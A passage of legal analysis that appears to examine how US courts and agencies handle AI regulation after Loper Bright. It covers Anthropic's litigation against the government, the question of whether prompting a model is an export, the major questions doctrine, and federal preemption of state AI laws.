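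Fifteen groups of amici supported Anthropic in Washington, and one person, Thayer, supported the government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and its allies asked to take part 83 minutes after Anthropic filed its emergency motion, so they had evidently prepared in advance. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, filed with EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute. The American Civil Liberties Union filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, supported it in a personal capacity. A group of 149 former judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote their brief.

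Four trade associations, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council, filed briefs at the emergency stage and again on April 22, with TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). Their members sell to the government and could face the same label. The Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, warned of "substantial business uncertainty" after the court refused the stay.

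The briefs had a visible effect only in California. In Washington, fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government, but Anthropic did not win. To win on retaliation in California, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Lin cited a brief in which trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" at other companies, and another from 38 people who work in AI. The government had not disputed the point, so Anthropic would probably have won it without the briefs.

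An association that wants to influence a judge should focus on facts the party cannot supply, such as what the association's members have had to stop selling. Its brief can also start a longer campaign. A week after the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and warned contractors about the uncertainty it creates.

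### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also points to the conflict with Lin's ruling.

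The full court had not decided whether to take the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts refuse the great majority of requests for full-court review, but Anthropic's petition is stronger than most because a judge on the panel dissented and the dispute is important.

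A full rehearing would require the votes of a majority of the court's active judges. Granting one would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Department could keep excluding Claude until the court ruled or granted a stay. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices most often take cases when appeals courts have read the same statute differently, and the two rulings on Anthropic concern different statutes.

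## Arguing what a statute allows after the end of Chevron deference

The two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed partly over what Congress meant by words such as "adversary" and "manipulate". Until June 2024, when a statute was unclear, government lawyers could often ask a judge to accept the agency's reading even if the judge preferred another. They can no longer make that argument, which an agency would often need when relying on an older law to regulate AI.

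### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Chevron deference dates from a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could change one piece of equipment without a permit if it offset the extra emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court upheld the policy with a two-step test:

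1. The judge asked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If it had, the agency's view made no difference.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable.

Forty years later, fishing companies challenged a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Congress had not clearly said who should pay. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the APA makes courts responsible for deciding "all relevant questions of law", and that judges must find the one best reading of even an ambiguous statute. Justice Kagan, in dissent, argued that Congress would rather leave such gaps to specialists. She doubted that many judges would feel confident deciding when a chain of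 amino acids counts as a "protein".

Agencies still get deference on many questions, as the imaginary testing rule shows.

| Dispute over the testing rule | How a judge decides it now |
|---|---|
| What the Defense Production Act means | By the judge's own best reading; the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades |
| How the agency used a power that Congress expressly left to its discretion | The judge fixes the limits of the power, then asks whether the agency reasoned sensibly within them |
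| Whether a model can help an amateur attack a network | The judge normally accepts the agency's finding if the evidence supports it |
| Where to set the computing threshold | The judge asks only whether the choice was arbitrary and capricious |
| What the agency's own regulation means | The judge sometimes defers, under *Kisor v. Wilkie* |

*Skidmore* deference, the limited weight that judges give to persuasive agency views, is named after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 case about whether employees' waiting time counted as work. A judge considers how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent. Interpretations that an agency adopted soon after Congress passed the law and then kept are especially useful. An agency applying a 1950 statute to AI for the first time cannot offer one, so it has to rely on its reasoning.

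An agency is much safer in court if Congress gave it discretion. Roberts described statutes that do this by telling an agency to define a term, letting it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of his examples requires companies to report defects in nuclear facilities that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. No federal statute has a similar clause for AI incidents.

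The Defense Production Act has flexible wording. It lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering the act. An agency defending the testing rule would lead with those words. A developer would reply that the reports must still help to administer a law about industry and national defense, and that most safety tests of a commercial chatbot do not. The judge would decide whether the reports fall within the act without deferring to the agency's reading.

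### What happens to older rulings

Roberts wrote that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions remain good law, including the 1984 decision on the Clean Air Act. A court's reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overturn one of them.

Judges have had to work out how far this protection reaches. In *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, reviewed the FCC's revived net neutrality rules. The internet providers argued that a 2005 Supreme Court decision barred the rules. That decision had used Chevron to uphold an FCC ruling that classified cable internet as an "information service" and so kept it free of the strictest regulation. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the Sixth Circuit held that *Loper Bright* preserved only the "specific agency actions" that the Supreme Court had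 found lawful, and that the 2024 rules were a different action. The judges then interpreted the statute themselves and still ruled for the providers.

Other courts may read the protection more broadly. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), by a lawyer at Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomed the end of Chevron, lists as open questions whether the protection covers an agency's interpretation or only the particular action, and whether it extends to appeals court decisions.

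The narrow view would do AI regulators little harm, since they have almost no old rulings to protect. The effect on future rulings matters more. Under Chevron, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another. Now, once a court has found the best reading, later officials must follow it unless a higher court rejects it or Congress amends the statute. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* warns that this encourages a race to the courthouse, in which each side tries to get its reading settled first. An AI developer that wants to limit the FTC's powers has good reason to pick an early case with sympathetic facts, and a safety group has the same reason to avoid a weak one.

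The fear that agencies would constantly reverse their interpretations, one of the Court's reasons for ending Chevron, may have been exaggerated. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* covers two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit upheld under Chevron, and reports that agencies seldom changed their interpretations afterwards. The FCC was unusual in reversing its position on net neutrality with almost every change of president.

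### Whether prompting a model is an export

No court has decided whether a company exports anything, under the statute, when a foreign national types a prompt into its model and gets a reply. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 raised that question.

Under the export regulations, sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. So is any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the rules treat it as an export to that person's home country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs.

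If a Canadian engineer in Boston uses Fable 5 through a website, the question is whether Anthropic has released the model's technology to her. If she goes home to Toronto and uses it there, the question is whether Anthropic has sent the model out of the country. In both cities she receives text the model has written, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review relies on a 2016 rule in which the department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. The rule also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because the person has not learned anything about it. The department had also classified cloud computing, which looks a lot like renting time on a hosted model, as a service outside the export regulations.

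The department's best reply is that access to a model can give away the technology behind it. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models this way, so the company would struggle to deny that the danger is real.

But a user might distill the model only later, with a great many prompts, so the argument depends on potential access, which the department rejected as a test in 2016. The essay also compares distillation to recovering source code from object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this with much effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. Distillation is also slow, and it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights. The comparison is persuasive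 but not conclusive, because a good enough imitation could do the same harm.

Another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's reply could itself be the technology if it contains information that someone needs to build a controlled item, such as a weapon part. The company has plainly released that reply to the user. This is the department's soundest theory, but it supports controlling particular answers rather than a whole model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter required a license for the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

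The government could also point to the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services. But those sanctions rest on the 1977 emergency powers law, not the export statute, and if anything they suggest that officials name cloud services when they mean to restrict them.

A judge looking for the best reading would probably hold that prompting a hosted model does not release it. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights is a different case, since the weights are the technology. *Skidmore* would not help the department much, because the department's position contradicts what it said in 2016 and it has explained so little that the Harvard essay has to guess at its argument. The letter might not have received deference even under *Chevron*, which judges had mostly reserved for formal rules and rulings since 2001.

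The department could still win, because export controls are exempt from APA review and a court may uphold the department's reading even if another is better. However, the exemption may not entirely prevent judges from interpreting the statute independently. National Review's *Supreme Court on Loper Bright* (2025) reports that six justices again held that judges should interpret the law for themselves in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), which involved a different statute.

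### An agency's reading of its own regulations

Part of the export question is about a regulation, and *Loper Bright* concerned only statutes. Since the 1940s, courts have often deferred to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations, a practice known as Auer deference. The Supreme Court came close to ending it in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Five justices kept it, but only out of respect for precedent and in a much weaker form, according to *After Chevron*, a law firm's analysis by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin.

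After *Kisor*, a judge defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation only when the regulation is still unclear after the judge has tried all the usual methods of interpretation. That reading must also be reasonable, represent the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect considered judgment rather than an argument made up for a lawsuit. A sudden reversal that catches companies by surprise usually gets no deference.

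If Commerce asked for this deference on the word "release", it would struggle on the last two points. A developer might use the same doctrine to ask the judge to follow the 2016 explanation, which the department published with a formal rule. Either way, the judge would still have to check the statute, because an agency cannot use its own regulation to claim more power than Congress gave it.

*Kisor* discourages an agency from issuing a vague AI rule and deciding later what it means. If the testing rule required "adequate" tests and the agency announced two years later that only its preferred test was adequate, a developer could argue that it had no fair warning.

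### Rulings on technology regulators since 2024

In the net neutrality case, the Sixth Circuit had to decide which of two terms in the Communications Act describes broadband. Companies that provide a "telecommunications service" simply carry data and face heavy regulation. An "information service" offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise using information. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018 and restored it in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the first two decisions under *Chevron*, even though they contradicted each other. The Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service, writing that *Loper Bright* let it "end the FCC's vacillations".

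A chatbot fits that definition at least as well as a broadband connection does. The FCC would therefore find it very hard to regulate AI developers as carriers, and would need other legal authority for the reporting standard that President Trump asked it to consider. These are inferences, since the Sixth Circuit did not discuss AI.

**Laboratory tests.** In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worried about inaccurate results, issued a rule that treated tests developed and used within a single laboratory as medical devices. Trade associations sued in Texas, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down the rule nationwide. The judge held that the law on medical devices plainly did not cover the tests, and regarded them as professional services rather than manufactured products. The FDA had adapted its explanation to *Loper Bright* by arguing that its view was the "best reading" of the law,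 but the judge was not persuaded. The Trump administration did not appeal.

Companies that sell access to AI models could make the same distinction between products and services that is already used to argue about cloud computing and exports. The FDA has a stronger case for regulating AI inside a scanner or other device than for regulating a general chatbot that answers medical questions. The agency's experience also shows that a rule on a new technology needs a future administration willing to defend it.

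Bamberger and colleagues note that a Texas judge cited *Loper Bright* when she temporarily blocked an FTC ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor. In August 2024 she set the ban aside, holding that the commission could not issue binding rules of that kind on unfair competition. The FTC can still sue individual AI companies and make rules on deception through a separate, slower procedure, but the decision is a precedent against industry-wide competition rules.

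Courts have deferred more to agencies' scientific findings. In September 2025 a federal judge in Indiana decided for himself what "analogous" meant in a drug law but let the FDA judge whether a product was comparable to a protein, according to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*. An AI agency could expect similar deference if it found that a model could help someone build a weapon, provided it had clear authority to assess that risk.

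State courts do not have to follow *Loper Bright* when they interpret state law, which is where most AI rules now come from. *Loper Bright's First Six Months* (Craig, 2025) describes how widely states differ in their early reactions to the decision. The Hawai'i Supreme Court criticized it at length and still accepts an agency's reading of a statute unless it is "palpably erroneous". Indiana's legislature abolished deference from July 2024, and North Carolina's highest court rejected it that December. California courts decide how much weight to give an agency's reading based on the circumstances, roughly as federal courts do under *Skidmore*. So a business that thinks California's privacy agency defined "automated decisionmaking" too broadly can ask a judge to interpret the statute independently, but the judge will still consider the agency's reasons.

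### How often agencies win

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, is the usual baseline. It examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71% of them, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied Chevron than when they did not.

The most detailed count since then is *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors strong regulation. It covers 91 lower court decisions from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It counts a decision as an agency win if the judge agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the rule failed for another reason.

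| How the judge resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling settled the question | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| Judge's own best reading, using *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Judge's own best reading, without them | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| **All cases** | **91** | **52 (57%)** |

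The fall from 71% to 57% is probably real, though a sample of 91 could easily be off by ten points either way. The fall may also reflect which cases people brought. Many challenges in those months attacked Biden-era rules, and the new administration stopped defending some of them.

The center advises challengers to argue that a statute is unambiguous and agencies to argue that it gives them discretion. The advice for agencies is sound, because discretion depends on particular words that a lawyer can point to. The advice for challengers partly confuses cause and effect, because a judge who thinks an agency is wrong will often say that the statute is clear. The 21% therefore partly measures how judges describe their conclusions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objects that *Loper Bright* does not require judges to look for ambiguity.

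The foundation also argues that the lower success rate is healthy because Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. The rates alone cannot settle this, since they would look the same whether judges were correcting overreach or overruling sensible readings.

Shaw (2026), in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*, reported a similar overall figure from Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer, who told a tax conference in January 2026 that agencies were still winning about 60% of the time. The long-run effect of ending Chevron may be even smaller at the FDA. Orr (2026), in *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron*, found that the agency won about as often before 1984 as it did under Chevron, although judges came to rely heavily on the doctrine in their opinions.

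New rules have done much worse than these averages. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, Craig's summary of the same study, reports that federal courts invalidated almost 84% of the new rules they reviewed in the first six months after *Loper Bright*, while agencies did far better with individual orders and other actions. Craig points out that many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway, and six months is a short period that includes many disputes already under way in courts the challengers had chosen. Even so, the testing rule would be a new rule, so its supporters should not rely much on an average that includes immigration orders and benefit decisions.

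### The 2024 predictions about AI

At the hearing in January 2024, Justice Kagan worried that without Chevron the government would be less able to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of AI. In her dissent that June, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?", and predicted that courts would play "a commanding role" in every area of regulation.

In May 2024, after the Supreme Court had heard the case but before it ruled, *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) predicted that ending deference would lead to fewer and less aggressive regulations. Bullock expected the effect to be worse for AI than for other fields because AI changes quickly, surprises its developers, and falls under statutes whose drafters could not have imagined it. One example is section 5 of the FTC Act, whose wording dates from 1938.

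In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published in Hyperdimensional that July, Dean Ball expected a slower and messier result. Ball, a policy writer who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, agreed with the Court but thought judges would interpret laws unevenly. He also feared that agencies would avoid courts by using guidance and private pressure, which he called "governance by email". *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts* (Murdick and Daniels, 2024) urged agencies to rely on powers they already had and to improve AI literacy among officials and judges.

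So far Ball's prediction has held up best. In 2026 the government restricted two leading models by private letter and agreed on an unpublished framework with developers. The end of Chevron is probably not the main reason, because the Commerce Department already had the power to send private letters and its exemption from APA review before 2024, and the Trump administration did not want binding AI safety rules.

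Bullock's prediction is harder to test for AI, because no federal AI safety rule has reached a court. The FTC proposed a policy statement on AI rather than a regulation, as he might have expected, but an agency with few AI staff and a president who wanted quick action might have done that under Chevron too. In health care, where there are more cases, lawsuits and court opinions cited *Loper Bright* less often than commentators had expected, and most courts that cited it did so in passing.

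Kagan was right that judges would gain influence, though not in the way she described. Judge Lin's reading of "adversary" decided much of Anthropic's California case, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act helped decide the company's other case. But both cases concerned the government's power as a customer. No judge has yet had to decide how a law limits what a developer may train or release, which is what Kagan asked about.

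Bullock also suggested a remedy that both conservative and liberal judges would accept. Congress could pass a law authorizing the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" at its own discretion, and a court would then ask only whether the definition stayed within that discretion. Congress has not passed such a law.

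## Using the major questions doctrine against an AI rule

Because Congress has not passed a law like the one Bullock suggested, opponents of a federal AI rule can also invoke the major questions doctrine. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to claim power over a matter of vast economic or political significance. Since *Loper Bright*, judges already choose the best reading of a statute themselves. The doctrine lets challengers argue further that vague wording cannot support such power, even if the words could be read the agency's way.

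### How a court decides that a question is major

The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA limit power plants' emissions based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually read that phrase to mean cleaner equipment or better operation at each plant. In 2015 it set limits that assumed power companies would move generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly let the agency decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal.

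A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the same six justices stopped the Biden administration from canceling about $430 billion in student debt. The administration had relied on a 2003 law that let the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency.

A lawyer using these cases against an AI rule would take a judge through five steps:

1. **Define the power.** The judge considers how far the agency's reading would reach, as well as what the agency has done with it so far. When health officials banned evictions during the pandemic, the Court asked whether the same reading would let them order free grocery deliveries to the sick.
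2. **Look for novelty.** It counts against an agency if nobody has used the statute this way in decades.
3. **Compare the agency's old job with the new one.** The EPA had regulated pollution, and its 2015 plan would have put it in charge of the mix of energy sources.
4. **Measure the stakes.** Judges look at the money, the number of people affected, and whether Congress has been arguing over the same policy. The eviction ban involved nearly $50 billion, and a workplace vaccine rule that the Court blocked in 2022 covered 84 million people.
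5. **If the question is major, look for clear authorization.** A statute that names the power is the best evidence.

Judges disagree about how much of this a challenger must prove. Justice Gorsuch argued in 2022 that great political significance or billions of dollars in private costs could be enough. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky, legal director of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, counts at least five justices who also require the power to be new and to transform the agency's role. Almost any serious AI rule would be major on Gorsuch's test, because the industry is huge and the public argument over it is fierce, but on the stricter test an agency that uses an old power in its usual way is safe from this challenge even if the subject is AI.

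The justices also disagree about what "clear" means. Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a special rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, so the government can lose even if its reading is slightly better. He looks at whether the agency relies on an obscure provision, how old the statute is, how the agency used to read it, and whether the subject fits the agency's expertise. Justice Barrett treats the doctrine as ordinary reading with common sense. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. Those words could cover a trip to an out-of-town amusement park, but no sensible babysitter would read them that way without some further sign that the parent meant it.

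### How the justices divided over tariffs

The Supreme Court's latest major questions case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, concerned tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the 1977 emergency powers act. That act lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs. On February 20, 2026, six justices ruled that it did not authorize the tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine.

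| Justices | Tariffs | Use of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applied it, though Gorsuch and Barrett wrote separately about how it works |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Found it unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gave the answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Accepted it for domestic policy but not here |

Chief Justice Roberts went through the factors in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. No president had used the act for tariffs in the 50 years it had existed. The government itself said the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade agreements worth $15 trillion. When Congress had delegated tariff powers in other statutes, it had used words such as "duty" and set limits, for example 15% for 150 days. Anyone arguing that an agency lacks a power can make the same comparison with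 other statutes. A challenger to compulsory licensing of AI models could point to drugs and nuclear reactors, for which Congress wrote approval systems into the statutes.

Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergencies. The Court had already rejected that argument in *Nebraska*, and he quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". When discussing how much power the government was claiming, he also pointed out that a president can declare an emergency alone, but ending one in practice takes enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

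Sarinsky counts as many as eight justices who now lean toward Barrett's view that the doctrine is a way of finding a statute's best reading. He relies partly on hints, such as Roberts quoting Barrett's earlier concurrence three times and Gorsuch's not at all. He also counts Kagan's group, which seems to reject the doctrine altogether. He may be right about how these justices would vote, but the tariff case produced no majority opinion on this point for lower courts to follow. They must still apply *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, where the majority relied on the doctrine.

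### The 2024 proposal on reporting by developers

The imaginary testing rule has a close real counterpart. On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report to it every quarter if they were doing, or planned within six months to do, either of two things:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with fast connections between its machines

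The bureau would then send the company questions about its training plans, its protection of model weights against theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds. It had tried the idea in a pilot survey earlier that year.

The proposal rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Critics of Biden's AI order, including Republican senators and conservative legal groups, had complained since 2023 that he was misusing a Cold War law about military supply when there was no AI emergency. Groups worried about catastrophic risk mostly supported the reporting. The complaint about an emergency is weak, because section 705 does not require one. It also covers information for studies of whether American industry can support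 the national defense, and the department had run such surveys for decades.

A challenger's better argument is that the proposal's questions had a different purpose from those in the usual survey. The usual survey asked an industry once what it could produce and where its supply might fail. The proposal would have created a permanent duty to report how companies test a commercial product for danger. Officials justified it by saying that defense contractors were building these models into military equipment, so the government had to know that the models were reliable and secure. If that reasoning is enough, it could also apply to cars, medicines or office software, and the department could require safety reports from almost any industry. A judge at the first step would want to know what limits the department's power.

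The government could answer that the department was only collecting information. Under the proposal, it could not have stopped a training run, ordered a change to a model or delayed a release. The cost of fifteen companies filling in forms is also very small compared with the $430 billion in *Nebraska*. A challenger would have to measure the stakes by the importance of AI, an approach with some precedent. In 2000 the Court cited the tobacco industry's place in the economy when it held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate cigarettes. But the FDA's reading of its statute would have required it to ban cigarettes, which is a much larger power than collecting reports.

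The government would probably have won on the major questions doctrine, at least under the stricter test. It would have been less certain to win on ordinary interpretation, because a judge could, without calling the question major, decide that red-team results have too little to do with military supply. If the department had added a power to block a model, the doctrine would have become the challenger's best argument.

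No court ruled on these questions. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, less than a month before the presidential election, and the department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. California later imposed a similar threshold and reporting duties by statute, in SB 53. Nobody can raise the major questions doctrine against that law, because the legislature itself made the decision.

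### Agencies that claim to displace state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws exposed his own administration to challenges under the doctrine. Besides creating the litigation task force, the order asked two agencies to help with preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already asked, in its September 2025 inquiry, whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit telephone companies from offering service, which Section 253 of the Communications Act bars state laws from doing. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reports that the day after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would also start proceedings on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. The agency appears not to have adopted such a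 standard.

The 23 attorneys general who answered the inquiry, including California's, argued that Congress had never given the FCC authority to decide the "very major question" of the states' role in overseeing AI. They cited the 2022 vaccine case and an older rule that Congress must be "unmistakably clear" when it upsets the balance between federal and state power. To show how far the agency's reading might stretch, they wrote that if any law touching the use of AI were open to preemption, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations.

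Section 253 explicitly tells the FCC to preempt certain state laws, and agencies usually lack such an explicit grant in major questions cases. But the grant protects telecommunications service. INCOMPAS, a telecom trade group that supported the inquiry, listed spam detection and call routing among the uses of AI it wanted covered. An FCC ruling that a state cannot stop a phone company from using AI to route calls might survive in court. A ruling against state laws on hiring software or frontier models would need another statute, and the Sixth Circuit's net neutrality decision makes one harder to find.

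The Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, which Trump had ordered to deal with state laws that require companies to change "truthful" outputs. The FTC argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed and replaced that law in May.

In a joint comment, EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future argued that the statement fails the major questions test because the commission was claiming a novel power over a general-purpose technology, based on broad words in an old statute. They added that using the commission's formal procedure for rules on deception would not change the result, because following the right steps cannot enlarge an agency's power. Their other main precedent is a 2010 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington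 threw out an FCC order against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. The FCC had issued the order in 2008 to enforce a policy statement, acting on a complaint that Public Knowledge had helped file, so Public Knowledge now relies on a ruling against an order it had sought.

Twenty-one attorneys general also opposed the statement, in a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They relied on older cases holding that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it, and did not invoke the major questions doctrine. Tennessee and Utah, which had signed the FCC comments, did not join. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) described the statement as a way around Congress, which had dropped proposals to block state AI laws in July and December 2025. That argument does not depend on the doctrine, but the dropped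 proposals would help a challenger who invoked it, because in *West Virginia* the justices thought it telling that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs.

The FTC could fairly respond that it claims no new power, because section 5 is itself federal law and federal law overrides any state law that truly conflicts with it. A court would decide whether a conflict exists, and EFF accepts that the commission may bring a case against a company that misleads its customers. A policy statement also binds nobody, so there may be nothing for a judge to set aside. The major questions doctrine becomes more useful to challengers if the commission writes a general accuracy standard for AI and treats state laws as void because they depart from it. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees that some state laws threaten free speech, but it still urged the commission to be restrained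 about its authority under section 5.

Many of the states now raising the doctrine defended the EPA in *West Virginia*. They can also argue that an AI rule intrudes on an area that states traditionally govern, which Gorsuch's 2022 opinion lists as a sign of a major question. Consumer protection is one of the oldest such areas.

### National security and foreign affairs

A president who wanted to require review of AI models before release would probably call it a national security measure. It is unsettled whether that would weaken the major questions doctrine. In a 2025 case, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Congress usually means to give presidents broad authority and flexibility in security and foreign policy, so judges should read statutes in those areas generously. He repeated the argument in his tariff dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined.

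Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs, in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He accepted that Congress may intend to leave presidents room in many foreign affairs and security matters, and that presidents have some powers of their own there. But the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, and the government admitted that a president has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. He did not decide whether the exception applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

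The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* concludes that the foreign setting made no legal difference in any of the opinions. This goes a little too far, since the setting is why Kavanaugh thought the doctrine did not apply. A Lawfare article suggests a narrower principle, that whether the doctrine applies depends on which branch of government holds the power, but says only "maybe" to whether the Court has adopted it. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *The Right Argument, But The Wrong Statutory Box* regards the use of the doctrine in foreign affairs as a break with past practice that the Court should have explained better.

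If ownership of the power is what counts, compulsory review of models looks more like a tariff than a military decision. A president can decide which software the armed forces use without much help from Congress. Deciding which software a company may sell to the American public is regulation of commerce, and that power belongs to Congress. The government's legal position would then depend on the form it chose:

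- **Voluntary review**, as under Executive Order 14409, gives the doctrine little to work on, because the government claims no power to compel anyone. A challenger would first have to prove that officials were forcing developers to take part.
- **An export control** has recent and explicit authority behind it as far as foreign access is concerned. The weak point is the effect at home. A challenger could say that Commerce had never before used this law to close a model to the public, and that Congress, in a law about exports, did not clearly approve a domestic shutdown.
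- **An order under the Defense Production Act** that barred release without approval would be the easiest to attack. It would be a new use of a 1950 statute, it would give officials control over a whole industry's products, and no text mentions licensing of software.

Export controls raise another difficulty because they are exempt from APA review. A company arguing that the department exceeded its powers therefore usually has to show a plain violation of the statute, whereas the major questions doctrine requires the government to show clear authorization. A vague statute would defeat the company under the first test and the government under the second. The tariff case helps the company somewhat, because the APA does not cover presidential decisions either, and six justices still interpreted the emergency act for themselves.

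Counting votes is speculative, but the tariff opinions suggest that three justices would be inclined to read a security statute broadly, so the government would need two more. Kagan's group might supply them for a reporting duty with decent textual support, since those justices do not require Congress to speak with special clarity. They seem much less likely to do so for licensing, because they just refused to find a power to tax in the word "regulate".

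### Vagueness, selective use and the case for leaving it to Congress

Critics say nobody can tell in advance which questions are major. Sarinsky counts at least five opinions in the tariff case that discuss the doctrine, none with a majority behind it, and reports that some lower courts have applied it based on significance alone. He also objects to Gorsuch's threshold of billions of dollars, because $2 billion is a modest cost in an economy of more than $30 trillion. *What Makes a Question "Major"?* (Lim, 2026) describes the justices' readings as inconsistent. This uncertainty is a problem for an agency working on AI, because its lawyers cannot say whether a rule that affects 15 companies today will look major in three years, when those companies may be far larger.

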